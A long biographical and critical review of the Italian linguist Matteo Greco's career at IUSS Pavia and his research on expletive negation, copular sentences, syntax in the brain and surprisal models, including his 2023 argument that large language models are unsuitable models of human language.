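# Matteo Greco, linguist at IUSS Pavia: career, research and the 2023 paper on language models

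## Training and posts at IUSS Pavia

Matteo Greco is an Italian linguist at the University School for Advanced Studies IUSS Pavia, a public school in Lombardy that offers honours courses and doctorates. He has been an associate professor there since March 2025, and official records give his name as Matteo Paolo Greco. He studies syntax, mainly negation and sentences with the verb "to be", and runs experiments on how people process these sentences while reading. Readers outside linguistics are more likely to know him from a short 2023 paper in the journal *Cortex*, in which he, Andrea Moro and Stefano Cappa argued that large language models are unsuitable models of the human language faculty. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text.

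### Some basic ideas

Syntax is the set of rules for combining words into phrases and sentences. English syntax allows "the dog chased the cat" but not "dog the cat chased the", which uses the same words.

Those rules work on groups of words. Linguists call the grouping of words into phrases inside larger phrases hierarchical structure, which is distinct from word order. For example, "old men and women" can be grouped in two ways without changing the order of the words. If "old" belongs with "men" alone, the women may be any age, but if it belongs with "men and women", everyone is old.

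Greco works within generative grammar, the research tradition begun by Noam Chomsky that describes a language as a system of rules in the speaker's mind. Chomsky's best-known example is "colorless green ideas sleep furiously". English speakers accept it as well formed, though it makes no sense and they had almost certainly never heard it before Chomsky printed it in 1957. They reject the same words in reverse order. According to the linguist David Adger in *The Autonomy of Syntax* (2017), Chomsky's 1957 book opens by arguing that neither probability nor meaning can explain which sentences are grammatical. The claim about probability matters for the later dispute over LLMs because an LLM works by estimating how probable the next piece of text is.

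An impossible language is an invented language whose rules no human language uses. Suppose a language forms negative sentences by putting "not" after the third word. "The boy is smart" becomes "the boy is not smart", which happens to be correct English, but "the boy next door is smart" becomes "the boy next not door is smart". A computer could easily apply this rule, but linguists know of no human language that places negation by counting words. Moro became known partly for his experiments on impossible languages, which are also the basis of the *Cortex* paper's central comparison.

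### From literature to linguistics

Greco first studied Italian literature and philology at the University of Pavia, where he took two degrees, each with top marks and honours. Giuseppe Polimeni supervised both theses. For his bachelor's degree, which he finished in 2010, Greco wrote about fifty years of commentary on one chapter of *I promessi sposi*, Alessandro Manzoni's nineteenth-century novel. From 2008 to 2010 he also sat on the university's governing board, which approves its budget.

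Greco had changed topic by the time of his 2012 master's thesis, which his *Curriculum vitae et studiorum* lists as "Negation in the Brain: observations on 'Negative Facts'". Moro and colleagues had earlier published a brain-imaging paper titled "Negation in the brain: modulating action representations", so Greco probably knew Moro's work before becoming his student.

In January 2013 he entered a doctoral programme in cognitive neuroscience and philosophy of mind that IUSS Pavia ran jointly with the Vita-Salute San Raffaele University in Milan. He finished in April 2017 with a thesis called "Surprise Negation Sentences: Expletive Negation and the Left Periphery". Expletive negation is a negative word that does not reverse the meaning of its sentence. In Italian, a speaker astonished to see Maria step off a train can exclaim "E non mi è scesa dal treno Maria?!", which contains *non* ("not")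 but means that Maria did get off. The left periphery is the region at the front of a sentence where Italian places, for instance, a topic the speaker wants to mention first.

Moro supervised the thesis. In *The Syntax of Surprise*, a book on the same subject, Greco (2020) thanks him as the supervisor who "showed me the amazing world of Linguistics for the first time". He also thanks Valentina Bambini for teaching him the experimental side of the subject, and Cristiano Chesi and Paolo Canal for help with computational and psycholinguistic questions. All three later became his co-authors. The book only partly overlaps with the thesis, since Greco changed much of the argument and added new material.

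Greco made two stays in the United States during his doctorate. From January to May 2014 he worked on Italian syntax at Yale University, hosted by Raffaella Zanuttini and Robert Frank. Zanuttini was an obvious person to visit because she had written on negation in the Romance languages. Frank later co-wrote two papers with Greco on a different subject, statistics and syntax in the brain, published in 2023 and 2024.

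Greco's second stay was at the University of Pennsylvania, from September 2016 to June 2017, where he combined linguistics with research on language teaching. During those months he also taught Italian at the Meredith School, in a project with the Italian consulate in Philadelphia, and he later wrote two articles about teaching it to young American children. During his doctorate he had held short teaching posts at a middle school and a high school in Italy, and had tutored general linguistics at San Raffaele for almost two years.

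### Posts since 2017

Greco returned to Pavia in October 2017 and has worked at IUSS ever since. His first post there was a postdoctoral position on Moro's project "Inverse Copula Sentences Across Languages", which he held until June 2020. A copular sentence uses "to be" to link a subject to a predicate, as in "a picture of the wall was the cause of the riot". An inverse copular sentence puts the predicate first, as in "the cause of the riot was a picture of the wall".

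He then spent a year on "Electrosyntax", a joint study of the brain's electrical activity by the Scuola Sant'Anna in Pisa and IUSS. PRIN, the Italian research ministry's programme of competitive national grants, funded it. Moro's entry in the international register of researchers, ORCID's *andrea moro* (2024), lists a grant with the same number under a different title, "Inner Speech Converter Technology (INSPECT)", running from January 2019 to June 2023. "Electrosyntax" therefore looks like a name for one part of a larger grant. According to the school's staff page, IUSS Pavia's *Greco Matteo Paolo*, his fellowship ended in 2020, while Greco counts the "Electrosyntax" year as a second postdoctoral post. His own account is more reliable because it gives dates by month and names the project.

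From July 2021 he was a research associate. In June 2022 he obtained the national qualification that Italian law requires of associate professors, and in the same month the school advertised a tenure-track post in linguistics. The contract was for three years, after which the school would assess the holder for a permanent associate professorship. Greco was the only applicant. According to IUSS Pavia's *Relazione finale* (2022), a panel of Cecilia Poletto of Padua, Denis Delfitto of Verona and Moro interviewed him on 27 September 2022. All three declared no conflict of interest. They gave him 74.5 points out of 100, with a pass mark of 60, and he started in October.

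The panel scored each of his publications and gave the highest possible mark to two articles from 2020. One, on the syntax of surprise negation, appeared in *Natural Language & Linguistic Theory*, and Greco wrote it alone. The other, in *Lingua*, reported an experiment on copular sentences that he carried out with Paolo Lorusso, Chesi and Moro.

Delfitto, Bambini and Carlo Cecchetto of Milan-Bicocca assessed Greco for promotion in February 2025. For his trial lecture, he drew one of three topics by number and got "a phenomenon between Latin and Italian". The next day he spoke about how sentence negation changed from Latin to Italian, with expletive negation as a special case, a subject he had published on in 2021 and 2022. The panel members rated the lecture excellent in their minutes, IUSS Pavia's *Procedura di valutazione ai sensi dell'art. 24, comma 5-bis, della Legge 240/2010* (2025).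 They also reviewed thirteen publications, eight of them in journals that Italian evaluators place in the top class. They described his research as theoretical syntax, partly experimental and with applications in computing, and approved the promotion unanimously.

Greco has taught courses on syntax and on negation at IUSS, and a 36-hour course in neurolinguistics, the study of language in the brain, at the University of Pavia. Since January 2023 he has sat on the board of the IUSS doctoral programme in theoretical and experimental linguistics. He also helped organise the 49th Incontro di Grammatica Generativa, the annual meeting of generative linguists in Italy, which Pavia hosted in February 2024.

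### Projects of his own

In November 2023 Greco became principal investigator of REACH ("REAding CompreHension for inclusion"). This is another ministry grant, from the part of the PRIN programme that draws on Italy's post-pandemic recovery plan. The project is about how children aged 9 to 13 understand difficult sentence structures and meanings when they read. It includes pupils with dyslexia and pupils whose first language is not Italian.

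Bilingualism Matters' *Reading Comprehension for Inclusion* describes the plan. The researchers first assess reading, writing and linguistic skills to find out which structures cause trouble and for whom. Some tasks test what a child has understood after reading. Others follow the reading as it happens, for example by tracking the child's eye movements, which can reveal a difficulty even when the child answers correctly afterwards. The final product is a guide for teachers, with a theoretical part and a part for use in class. Most of Greco's earlier experiments dealt with adults who read without difficulty, and the 2025 panel noted that the project had extended his research to atypical learning.

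He is also the scientific coordinator of a ministry-funded project on sentence structure by Anna Teresa Porrini, a researcher at the school. According to IUSS Pavia's *The structure of the sentence*, Porrini starts with a theoretical analysis in the generative framework and then runs experiments, including eye-tracking, with native speakers, second-language learners and people with linguistic vulnerabilities. Much of the project concerns small grammatical words that seem to add nothing to the meaning, such as expletive "not". Greco has published several studies with Porrini and Veronica D'Alesio since 2025, and a group has begun to form around a question he worked on largely alone ten years ago. His main partners abroad on the same question are M. Teresa Espinal and Xavier Villalba at the Autonomous University of Barcelona, whose projects he has belonged to since October 2020.

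### Working with Andrea Moro

Moro has been professor of general linguistics at IUSS since November 2010 and also teaches at the Scuola Normale in Pisa. He founded IUSS's research centre for neurocognition, epistemology and theoretical syntax (NEtS) and directed it for six years. Greco joined the centre in January 2013, at the start of his doctorate, and is still a member. Scuola Normale Superiore's *Andrea Carlo Moro* credits Moro with a unified theory of sentences with "to be" across languages and with finding how the brain responds to impossible languages. Moro argues from those findings that the rules of syntax are not arbitrary cultural conventions. Greco has taken up both lines of work and shares Moro's conclusion.

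In 2018 he also edited Chomsky's *Il mistero del linguaggio* and translated it into Italian. Cambridge Scholars Publishing's *Matteo Greco* describes the book as previously unpublished. Moro wrote the introduction, according to the catalogue entry for a review, *Recensione a N.Chomsky, Il mistero del linguaggio. Nuove prospettive*. The entry misprints the editor's name as "Matteo Negro".

Four years later Greco translated and edited *I segreti delle parole*, a book of conversations between Chomsky and Moro whose English edition is *The Secrets of Words*. Artificial intelligence is one of its topics. In the publisher's introduction to an extract, *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension*, Chomsky complains of "lots of hype and propaganda" from Silicon Valley. The Italian press picked up that theme at once. Il Foglio's *Perchè il cervello non ha ancora ceduto a un computer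 lo scettro* (2022) was headlined as an explanation of why the brain had not yet handed the sceptre of language to a computer. It appeared in June, five months before the release of ChatGPT. The scepticism of the *Cortex* paper was therefore not a reaction to the chatbot boom, since Greco had spent part of the year before the paper translating a version of it into Italian.

In 2024 Greco and Davide Mocci edited *A Cartesian dream*, a volume for Moro's sixtieth birthday, which they dedicated "To our Maestro". Most of the contributions are very short essays on a single point of linguistics or neuroscience, including ones by Frank, Bambini and Cappa. There are also two longer papers, by Chomsky and the syntactician Richard Kayne. The series editors, Guglielmo Cinque and Luigi Rizzi, had supervised Moro in Padua and Geneva. In the opening essay, Greco and Mocci place Moro in what Chomsky calls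 Cartesian linguistics, the idea that the general features of grammar reflect basic properties of the mind. In their view, Moro adds to this by looking for those properties in the brain.

Greco's publication list suggests that his research is only partly an extension of Moro's. The two presented surprise negation together at conferences in 2015 and 2016, and their handout for a Geneva workshop, *Surprise Negation Sentences (Snegs)*, defines the construction in much the same terms as the later book. But Greco alone wrote the articles that worked out the analysis. Moro co-wrote five of the twelve refereed journal articles, from 2019 to 2025, that Greco selected for his CV. Two of the five report reading experiments, one reports brain recordings, and two, both from 2023, argue against treating statistical models as accounts of human language. Greco wrote six of the remaining seven by himself,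 four on negation and two on language teaching.

Greco's and Moro's work overlaps most on the copula, which Moro studied decades before Greco did and which they still work on together. *Copular sentences as a window into locality*, a conference poster by Mocci, Greco and Moro, starts from the inverse copular sentences that Moro described in 1997. A reading study of such sentences, with Porrini and D'Alesio, followed in 2025.

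## Studies of negation and copular sentences

The exclamation of surprise is one of several Italian constructions with expletive negation, and much of Greco's research is about why *non* fails to negate in them. Another is the until-clause. "Rimarrò alla festa finché non arriva Gianni", literally "I-will-stay at-the party until not arrives Gianni", means "I will stay at the party until Gianni arrives", with or without *non*. A third is the comparative. "Luca è più alto di quanto non sia Gianni", literally "Luca is more tall of how-much not is Gianni", means "Luca is taller than Gianni".

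### Weak and strong expletive negation

Greco (2019), in *Is Expletive Negation a Unitary Phenomenon?*, argued that Italian has two kinds of expletive negation, which linguists commonly treat as one phenomenon. Weak expletive negation keeps some of the grammatical effects of ordinary negation, while strong expletive negation has none.

One of his tests uses *nessuno* ("nobody"), which normally needs *non* before the verb when it follows the verb. "Non è sceso dal treno nessuno" means "nobody got off the train", and Italian speakers reject the sentence without *non*. Until-clauses also allow *nessuno*, as in "finché non arriva nessuno" ("until somebody arrives"), so their negation is weak. Surprise negation is strong, because the exclamation about Maria getting off the train becomes ungrammatical when *nessuno* replaces her name. Ordinary negation excludes *già* ("already"), but surprise negation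 allows it. An astonished speaker can say "E Gianni non mi ha già finito i compiti?!" on finding that Gianni has already done his homework.

Intonation also sets surprise negation apart. In *Surprise Negation and Ethical Dative*, Greco and Moro (2015) pointed out that "non è scesa dal treno mia sorella" means that the speaker's sister did not get off the train when it is spoken as a plain statement, but that she did when the intonation mixes question and exclamation. The sentence can also include *mi* ("to me") as an ethical dative, a pronoun for someone whom the event affects but who takes no part in it. Greco shows in his book that adding *mi* rules out the plain denial.

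*Non* is obligatory here even though it negates nothing. Speakers can leave it out of the until-clause, but "E mi è scesa dal treno Maria?!" is not a possible sentence.

### Where the negative word sits

In his 2020 article and book on surprise negation, Greco starts from the standard generative assumption that sentences are built from the inside out. The innermost part contains the verb and its participants, in this case the verb for getting off, Maria and the train. A layer for tense surrounds this part, and the left periphery surrounds the tense layer. Sentences are also built in stages called phases, and a word that enters after a phase is complete cannot affect what is inside it.

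Ordinary *non* enters in the tense layer while the verb's phase is still open, so it can reverse the statement and support words like *nessuno*. A surprise sentence, in Greco's analysis, comes about differently:

1. The verb combines with its participants, and this phase closes.
2. The tense layer goes on top with no negation in it, which gives "mi è scesa dal treno Maria".
3. This whole chunk moves to the focus position in the left periphery, where Italian puts the part of a sentence that a speaker wants to highlight.
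4. Only now does *non* enter, directly above the focus position.

The result sounds much like an ordinary negative sentence because *non* still comes just before the rest of the clause, but the hierarchical structure is different. The verb's phase has closed, so *non* cannot license *nessuno* inside it. *Non* also attaches to a focused phrase here, whereas ordinary *non* attaches to the tense layer. In *Not-ACC-ing and not-NOM-that constructions*, Rossi, Chesi and Greco (2025) attribute the affirmative meaning to high negation acting on what the focus presupposes rather than on the statement itself. Roughly, the speaker's expectation was wrong, but Maria did arrive.

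Greco compares his idea that *non* can be too high in the sentence structure to have an effect with what happens in sentences with two clauses. "Non è bello che sia sceso dal treno nessuno" ("it is not nice that nobody got off the train") is ungrammatical because the *non* in the main clause cannot support a *nessuno* in the subordinate one. The journal's editor objected that negation in a higher clause can often support some words of this kind, as in the English "I don't think he ever came". Greco replied that Italian is stricter, since *mai* ("ever") needs a negation in its own clause.

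The analysis also accounts for facts not obviously related to negation. A surprise sentence can start with a topic, as in "E il libro, non me lo ha dato a Luca?!", about a book that someone gave to Luca. It cannot start with a focused phrase ("THE PEN he gave to Luca, not the book"), because the rest of the sentence already fills the focus position. For much the same reason, it can answer "What happened?" but not "Who got off the train?", since the whole sentence is new information.

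Under this proposal, Italian needs only one word *non*, which can enter the structure in two places, whereas some linguists had posited two different negations that happen to sound alike. But the proposal does not extend directly to until-clauses, where *nessuno* is still possible and *non* must therefore have some access to the verb.

### Rival accounts

A simpler idea is that the surprise sentence is a rhetorical question. English speakers can say "Didn't she just walk off the train?!" and mean that she did. This would help explain the negation, because listeners get the affirmative meaning from the way people use such questions. Di Caro (2025), in *Ethical Dative, Pseudo-Expletive Negation, and Mirative Go in Italian*, adopts this idea and lists "expletive negation within a rhetorical question" among several markers of surprise that Italian speakers can combine in one sentence. Greco had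 already rejected the idea in 2020. His best argument is again that a surprise sentence can answer "What happened?", while a negative rhetorical question apparently cannot.

Other linguists look for a meaning in the negative word itself. *Negation as a window on the non-sequential nature of language interpretation* (2018) argues that *non* in Italian comparatives and temporal clauses is essentially the hidden negation behind English "any" in the sense of "no matter which". Tsiakmakis (2025), who works on Greek, proposes that some expletive negatives express part of a modal meaning, roughly a ranking of possibilities. Greco can accept much of this, since the 2018 proposal concerns negatives that speakers may leave out, which he already separates from surprise negation. The disagreement is over whether position alone can make a negative word lose its force, and surprise negation is his best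 evidence that it can.

He has since extended the approach. Rossi and colleagues apply it to the social-media phrase "Not me losing my housekeys twice this year" and its Italian version, both of which mean that the speaker did lose them. English speakers accept "Not me already planning my vacation" but not "Not me being tired at all", which matches the pattern of strong expletive negation. The evidence is thin. It consists of posts on X, examples from earlier work, and the judgements of four English speakers and two Italians, one of them an author. In *The expletive interpretation of the Ethical Dative* (2025), Greco argues that the pronoun *mi* also enters the structure high up, outside the part that expresses who did what.

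### An experiment on surprise negation

If *non* does not affect the core of a surprise sentence, listeners should understand the sentence as they would an affirmative one. Greco, Canal and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Modulating “Surprise” with Syntax* by recording the eye movements of 34 Italian speakers. Each participant heard short stories. In one, Laura invites friends home and shows them her pet. Four photographs then appeared, showing a snake, a dog, a backpack and an air conditioner. The last sentence of the story was "the girl showed a snake", "the girl did not show a snake" or the surprise version, which has the same Italian words as the negative sentence but the surprise intonation. Each participant heard 20 sentences of each type among 40 fillers and answered a yes-no question after each sentence.

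The method works because people tend to look at what they are thinking about. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, people who knew a figure could only be red or green heard that it was not red, and eventually looked towards green. Greco and colleagues expected a similar shift to the dog only after ordinary negatives.

| Sentence | Correct answers | Answering time compared with affirmative | Looks at the object named (snake) | Looks at the likelier object (dog) |
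|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 99.97% | – | 26.1% | 28.7% |
| Negative | 99.96% | +55 ms (not significant) | 26.2% | 28.0% |
| Surprise | 91.88% | +236 ms | 24.9% | 29.8% |

The averages hardly differ, and the argument is based on how looks changed over time. After an ordinary *non*, participants looked away from the dog and came back to it later, as if they had first pictured the likely pet, dismissed it and then returned to it. They did not do this after affirmative or surprise sentences. Looks at the snake over time also showed no significant difference between affirmative and surprise sentences.

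That is decent evidence that people take surprise sentences as affirmative, but much weaker evidence for Greco's syntax. Surprise sentences start on a high pitch, so listeners could have known from the intonation, before hearing *non*, that the sentence was not a denial. Greco and colleagues acknowledge that intonation may have influenced the eye movements. Someone who thinks the sentence is a rhetorical question would also expect listeners to settle on the snake. Finding no difference among 34 people does not establish that there is none. Greco and colleagues attribute the extra errors and slower answers to a more complex structure, the unusual intonation and the work of fitting surprising news into the story, but the experiment cannot separate these causes.

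### Reading until-clauses

The more recent experiments use written sentences, which removes the problem of intonation, and they deal with weak expletive negation. In *Expletive negation in Italian temporal clauses*, Porrini, D'Alesio and Greco (2025) first found that until-clauses sounded more natural to Italian speakers with *non* than without it. They then used a self-paced reading task, where the reader presses a key to see each new piece of the sentence, and found that ordinary *non* slowed readers down but expletive *non* did not.

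In *Processing standard and expletive negation*, Porrini, Zanollo and colleagues (2026) used eye-tracking to compare expletive *non* in until-clauses and ordinary *non* in because-clauses with affirmative sentences. When readers first reached the verb, they spent longer on it after either kind of *non*. Total reading time, which includes any rereading, was longer only for ordinary negation. Porrini, Greco and their co-authors suggest that readers register expletive *non* as a negative word, and that the difference from ordinary negation arises when they work out what the whole sentence means.

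This moves Greco a little closer to linguists who deny that expletive negation is empty, at least for until-clauses. It also fits his label "weak", since a negation that still supports *nessuno* should leave some trace. The comparison is imperfect because the two kinds of *non* appeared in different kinds of clause.

### Copular sentences and raising

Greco's other main subject is Moro's theory of copular sentences. In this theory, "to be" combines with a small clause, which is a subject and a predicate joined without a verb, such as "the pictures of the wall" and "the cause of the riot". One of them then rises to the position before "to be", hence the name "raising analysis". If the subject rises, the sentence is canonical, as in "le foto del muro sono la causa della rivolta". If the predicate rises, the sentence is inverse, as in "la causa della rivolta sono le foto del muro". The Italian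 verb shows which phrase is the subject, because *sono* ("are") is plural in both sentences, agreeing with "le foto" ("the pictures") even when that phrase comes last.

The theory also predicts that speakers can ask about part of a predicate that follows the verb ("Which riot was a picture of the wall the cause of?") but not about part of a subject in the same position ("Which wall was the cause of the riot a picture of?"). In *Asymmetries in nominal copular sentences*, Greco, Lorusso, Chesi and Moro (2020) collected acceptability ratings for questions about subjects and predicates in canonical and inverse sentences. Questions about the predicate of a canonical sentence were rated highest, as the theory predicts. Among the rest, questions about predicates were rated higher than questions about subjects, and canonical sentences higher than inverse ones.

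The ratings formed a scale, although the theory allows only one of the four types. To explain the scale, Greco and his co-authors add a requirement that certain subjects come before the verb. Their participants also preferred canonical sentences when no question was involved, and some of the low ratings for inverse questions may reflect that preference.

*Asymmetries in Extraction From Nominal Copular Sentences* (Lorusso, Greco and colleagues, 2019), a companion paper, describes the method more fully. Forty Italian speakers rated the same four types of question from 1 to 7, with similar results, and 32 others read them word by word. These readers slowed down at "to be" in inverse sentences.

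In *An investigation of nominal copular sentences in three reading paradigms*, D'Alesio, Porrini, Greco and Moro (2025) left out the questions and compared plain canonical and inverse sentences. The ratings showed no difference, which is hard to reconcile with the preference found in 2020. Reading times did differ. Inverse sentences took more effort, and readers looked at the subject more often and for longer. Sentence structure still helped predict reading times after the researchers controlled for word length and frequency.

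Reading times can show that one sentence is harder than another made of the same kinds of phrase, and roughly where the difficulty starts, but not what structure the reader has built. Inferring a syntactic analysis from a delay requires assuming that more steps take more time. In the simple version of the raising analysis, exactly one phrase rises in either order, so this assumption predicts no delay. *Eye-Tracking Insights into Children's Processing of Copular Structures* (2025), a conference abstract, explains the delay with a more detailed version of Moro's theory, in which inverse sentences need extra operations. But inverse sentences are probably also rarer and more dependent on context, and either would slow a reader down whatever the syntax.

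The results in the abstract rule out the possibility that the children simply matched neighbouring words. The 36 participants, aged about ten, read inverse sentences in which a plural noun stood right next to the plural verb without being its subject, as in "la causa delle rivolte sono le foto del muro" ("the cause of the riots are the pictures of the wall"). Matching neighbouring words should have made these sentences easy. The children still spent longer on the noun after the verb than in canonical sentences, though they read the last word faster.

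In *Dative Clitics as Arguments and Adjuncts*, Greco and D'Alesio compared pronouns that a verb requires with pronouns that are optional, and found no difference in reading times between the two among children aged ten and eleven. They infer that adult-like processing emerges only in early adolescence, but the children may have known the difference without it slowing their reading.

Lorusso and colleagues also tested language software on copular sentences. In July 2019 Google Translate rendered the inverse sentence about the riot as "The cause of the uprising are the photos of the wall", keeping the Italian agreement in English. They also tried four parsers, programs that assign a grammatical structure to a sentence, and none distinguished canonical from inverse sentences. They concluded that native speakers can analyse such sentences and machines cannot, "yet". These tools are long out of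 date, but in this paper Greco was already comparing people and software on sentence structure, four years before the *Cortex* paper.

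## Studies of syntax in the brain and of word probability

Much of what Greco wrote with Moro about syntax in the brain builds on two brain-imaging studies from 2002 and 2003. Moro co-authored both. Greco, who turned to linguistics about ten years later, was not involved.

### Learning possible and impossible rules

For *Neural correlates for the acquisition of natural language syntax* (2002), Tettamanti, Moro and colleagues scanned 14 adults while they learned new rules of syntax. Some rules were of a type that human languages use, and others belonged to impossible languages. *The acquisition of natural language syntax* (Tettamanti and Weniger, 2003) describes the experiment more fully. The participants, who had grown up speaking only Italian, read Italian sentences with invented nouns and verbs, so that meaning could not help them. For example, "Molte tille bilbavano il daffio" has Italian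 endings and word order, and means something like "many tilles were bilbing the daffio".

| New rule | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The article comes right after its noun | Possible | molte tille bilbavano daffio il |
| The auxiliary verb comes right after its main verb | Possible | lo stoco artimando sta la bodova |
| The article comes right after the second word of the sentence | Impossible | molte tille il bilbavano raffio |
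| The auxiliary verb comes right after the third word of the sentence | Impossible | tutte le corade stanno si nagendo |

Participants were not told the rules. They read eight sentences that followed a rule, then judged eight more, pressing a button for each one that followed it. They did this four times for each rule.

Both types of rule activated a network at the front and top of both sides of the brain. Tettamanti and Weniger attribute this activity to general memory and learning. The possible rules also activated Broca's area, a region in the left frontal lobe that neurologists have long associated with grammar. The impossible rules instead activated two regions on the right side of the brain. Participants who used the possible rules more accurately had more activity in Broca's area, but accuracy with the impossible rules was unrelated to activity there.

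In *Broca's area and the language instinct* (2003), Musso, Moro and colleagues found a similar pattern with real foreign languages. They taught German speakers rules of Italian or Japanese, mixed with impossible ones. Activity in Broca's area rose as people learned the real rules, but not as they learned the impossible ones.

Two experiments with different materials make the finding more credible, but both are small by present standards. In the 2002 study, the direct comparison of possible and impossible rules used an analysis that describes the people scanned and does not by itself support conclusions about people in general. The rules also differ in more than one way. Applying an impossible rule requires counting words, while applying a possible one only requires finding the right noun or verb, which Italian speakers do all the time. Broca's area might therefore respond to a familiar way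 of handling sentences. According to a Nature Neuroscience press release, Gary Marcus and colleagues commented when the 2003 paper came out that several issues needed settling before anyone could call Broca's area the seat of universal grammar, the set of principles that all human languages are supposed to share.

### Two phrases with the same sound

Sentences with different syntax normally also sound different, so a difference in brain activity could be a response to the sound. In *High gamma response tracks different syntactic structures in homophonous phrases* (2020), Artoni, d'Orio and colleagues avoided this problem by using Italian phrases that sound the same but differ in syntax. "La porta" can mean "the door", where *la* is an article and *porta* a noun, or "brings her", where *la* is a pronoun and *porta* a verb. For example, "pulisce la porta con l'acqua" means "she cleans the door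 with water", and "domani la porta a casa" means "tomorrow he brings her home".

The two phrases also differ in hierarchical structure. An Italian object normally follows its verb, and in the generative analysis the pronoun *la* starts out after the verb and moves to the front, while the article does not move. To make the sound identical, Artoni and colleagues cut the phrase out of one recorded sentence and pasted it into the other.

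The team recorded from electrodes that surgeons had implanted in the brains of 23 people with severe epilepsy to locate the source of their seizures. They excluded eight patients because of abnormal recordings and five because none of their electrodes responded to the task. In the remaining ten, 242 recording points, about one in six of those in grey matter, responded differently to the two phrases. The difference was in very fast activity, between 150 and 300 cycles per second, and the verb phrase produced more of this activity at 74% of these points. The points were spread over both hemispheres, well beyond Broca's area.

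Moro was the senior author, and Greco was not involved. The team concluded that the extra activity reflected syntax, probably the movement of the pronoun, but admitted that the verb phrases were less predictable.

### Surprisal

Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is after the words that precede it. It is the negative logarithm of the word's probability in its context:

surprisal(word | context) = −log p(word | context)

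If "pulisce" ("cleans") occurs 1,000 times in a collection of texts and *la* is the next word 250 times, the probability of *la* after "pulisce" is 1/4 and its surprisal, using base-2 logarithms, is 2 bits. If "donna" ("woman") occurs 6,400 times and *la* is the next word 100 times, the probability is 1/64 and the surprisal is 6 bits. A word that is certain to come next has a surprisal of 0.

These numbers are made up, but the real ones differ in the same direction. After "cleans", a listener expects an object, which often starts with an article. After "the woman", a verb phrase could start with many different words, and a pronoun is one of the less likely ones. Artoni and colleagues counted words in Italian web texts and found significantly higher surprisal for the pronoun *la* than for the article. Of the sentences with high surprisal, 84% contained verb phrases.

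Psychologists have known for decades that unexpected words are harder to process, and brain activity tends to rise with surprisal. Artoni and colleagues replied that surprisal could not be the whole explanation, because the noun and the verb *porta* did not differ in surprisal, yet the difference in brain activity was clearest at that word. This reply is fairly weak, because *porta* follows *la* within a fraction of a second, and the response to an unexpected *la* could easily continue into the next word. The team had also chosen the responsive recording points by comparing high- and low-surprisal sentences, which makes it hard to separate surprisal from syntax afterwards.

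### Four ways to calculate a probability

Greco came to this research through his "Electrosyntax" post. The same grant paid for *False perspectives on human language* (Greco, Cometa et al., 2023), which addresses the problem of surprisal. Moro had the idea for the paper, and Greco, its first author, developed the method with Andrea Cometa, Fiorenzo Artoni and Robert Frank.

Greco and his co-authors argue that researchers are wrong to treat surprisal and syntax as rival explanations. Surprisal is calculated from a probability, which has to come from some model of the language, and that model may or may not include syntax. A model can treat a sentence as a string of words or as a hierarchical structure, and it can predict either the word itself or only its class, such as noun, verb or article. Combining these choices gives four kinds of surprisal.

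| | Predicts the word | Predicts the word class |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence as a string | N-gram surprisal | Word-class surprisal |
| Sentence as a hierarchical structure | Lexical surprisal | Syntactic surprisal |

An n-gram model estimates the probability of a word from the few words just before it, as in the example with "pulisce". With a context of two words, it can give "magazine" a higher probability than "cat" after "read the" and a lower one after "fed the". With only one word, the context is "the" in both cases, so the probabilities are the same. Longer contexts are more informative but occur less often, which makes their counts unreliable. Using word classes reduces this problem because there are only a few of them, but it removes the distinction between "cat" and "magazine".

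Chomsky's 1957 objection to all such models is that the relevant word can be any distance away. In "the letters that my neighbour found in the attic are old", the verb "are" is plural because of "letters", and a speaker can always add more words between the two.

The hierarchical models use a grammar with a probability for each rule. One rule might be that a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase, and another that a verb phrase consists of a verb and a noun phrase. The probability of a structure is the product of the probabilities of the rules used in it. To find a word's surprisal, the program adds up the probabilities of all structures that fit the sentence before the word, does the same with the word included, and divides the second total by the first. The surprisal is the negative logarithm of the result.

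Greco and his co-authors then split this surprisal in two, using a method that the computational linguist Brian Roark and colleagues published in 2009. Suppose that after "la donna" the grammar gives a probability of 1/8 to a verb phrase that starts with a pronoun, and that one such pronoun in four is *la*. The probability of *la* is then 1/8 × 1/4 = 1/32, and its surprisal is 5 bits. Three of these bits come from the structure (the syntactic surprisal) and two from the choice of word (the lexical surprisal).

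### The sentences and what a listener can know

The team wrote 150 sentences containing phrases like "la porta", in three conditions that differ in how soon a listener can tell which reading is right.

| Condition | Examples | Number | When the reading becomes clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly predictable | "Pulisce la porta con l'acqua" (she cleans the door with water); "La donna la porta domani" (the woman brings her tomorrow) | 30 noun phrases, 30 verb phrases | At *la* |
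| Weakly predictable | "Ieri la porta era aperta" (yesterday the door was open) | 30 noun phrases | At *porta* |
| Unpredictable | "Forse la porta è aperta" (maybe the door is open); "Forse la porta a casa" (maybe he brings her home) | 30 noun phrases, 30 verb phrases | After *porta* |

In the weakly predictable sentences, "ieri" ("yesterday") requires a past tense. The verb *porta* is in the present tense, so *porta* can only be the noun here. This condition has no verb phrases because Italian does not allow them there.

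A good model of a listener should distinguish the readings exactly where a listener can. Only syntactic surprisal came close. At *la*, it was the only measure that differed between all three types of predictable phrase. At *porta*, word-class surprisal also differed between all three, while the two measures based on predicting words showed no differences.

Greco and his co-authors also trained classifiers to sort the items into two groups using only the surprisal values of the two words. They trained each classifier on nine tenths of the items and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this until every tenth had been used for testing.

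| Task | Could a listener do it? | Word-class surprisal | Syntactic surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun or verb, strongly predictable phrases | Yes | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Noun or verb, all predictable phrases | Yes | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Noun or verb, unpredictable phrases | No | 100% | Slightly above chance |
| Predictable or unpredictable phrase | Yes | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

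N-gram and lexical surprisal did significantly worse on the three tasks that a listener could do.

### How far the conclusion holds

Greco and his co-authors conclude that only models combining hierarchical structure with word classes succeed. On accuracy alone, this is wrong, since word-class surprisal, which uses no hierarchical structure, did at least as well on every task. Their case depends on the unpredictable phrases, where word-class surprisal's perfect score counts as a failure because someone who has heard only "forse la porta" can't know whether "la porta" means "the door" or "brings her".

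But the score is perfect because the researchers supply the class of each word when they calculate word-class surprisal. In "forse la porta è aperta" they have already labelled *la* as an article and *porta* as a noun, so the labels contain the answer. A string model that had to guess the classes from the words heard so far, as a listener does, would give both readings the same values and would not make this mistake. The paper did not include such a model, so it does not show that the error comes from ignoring hierarchical structure.

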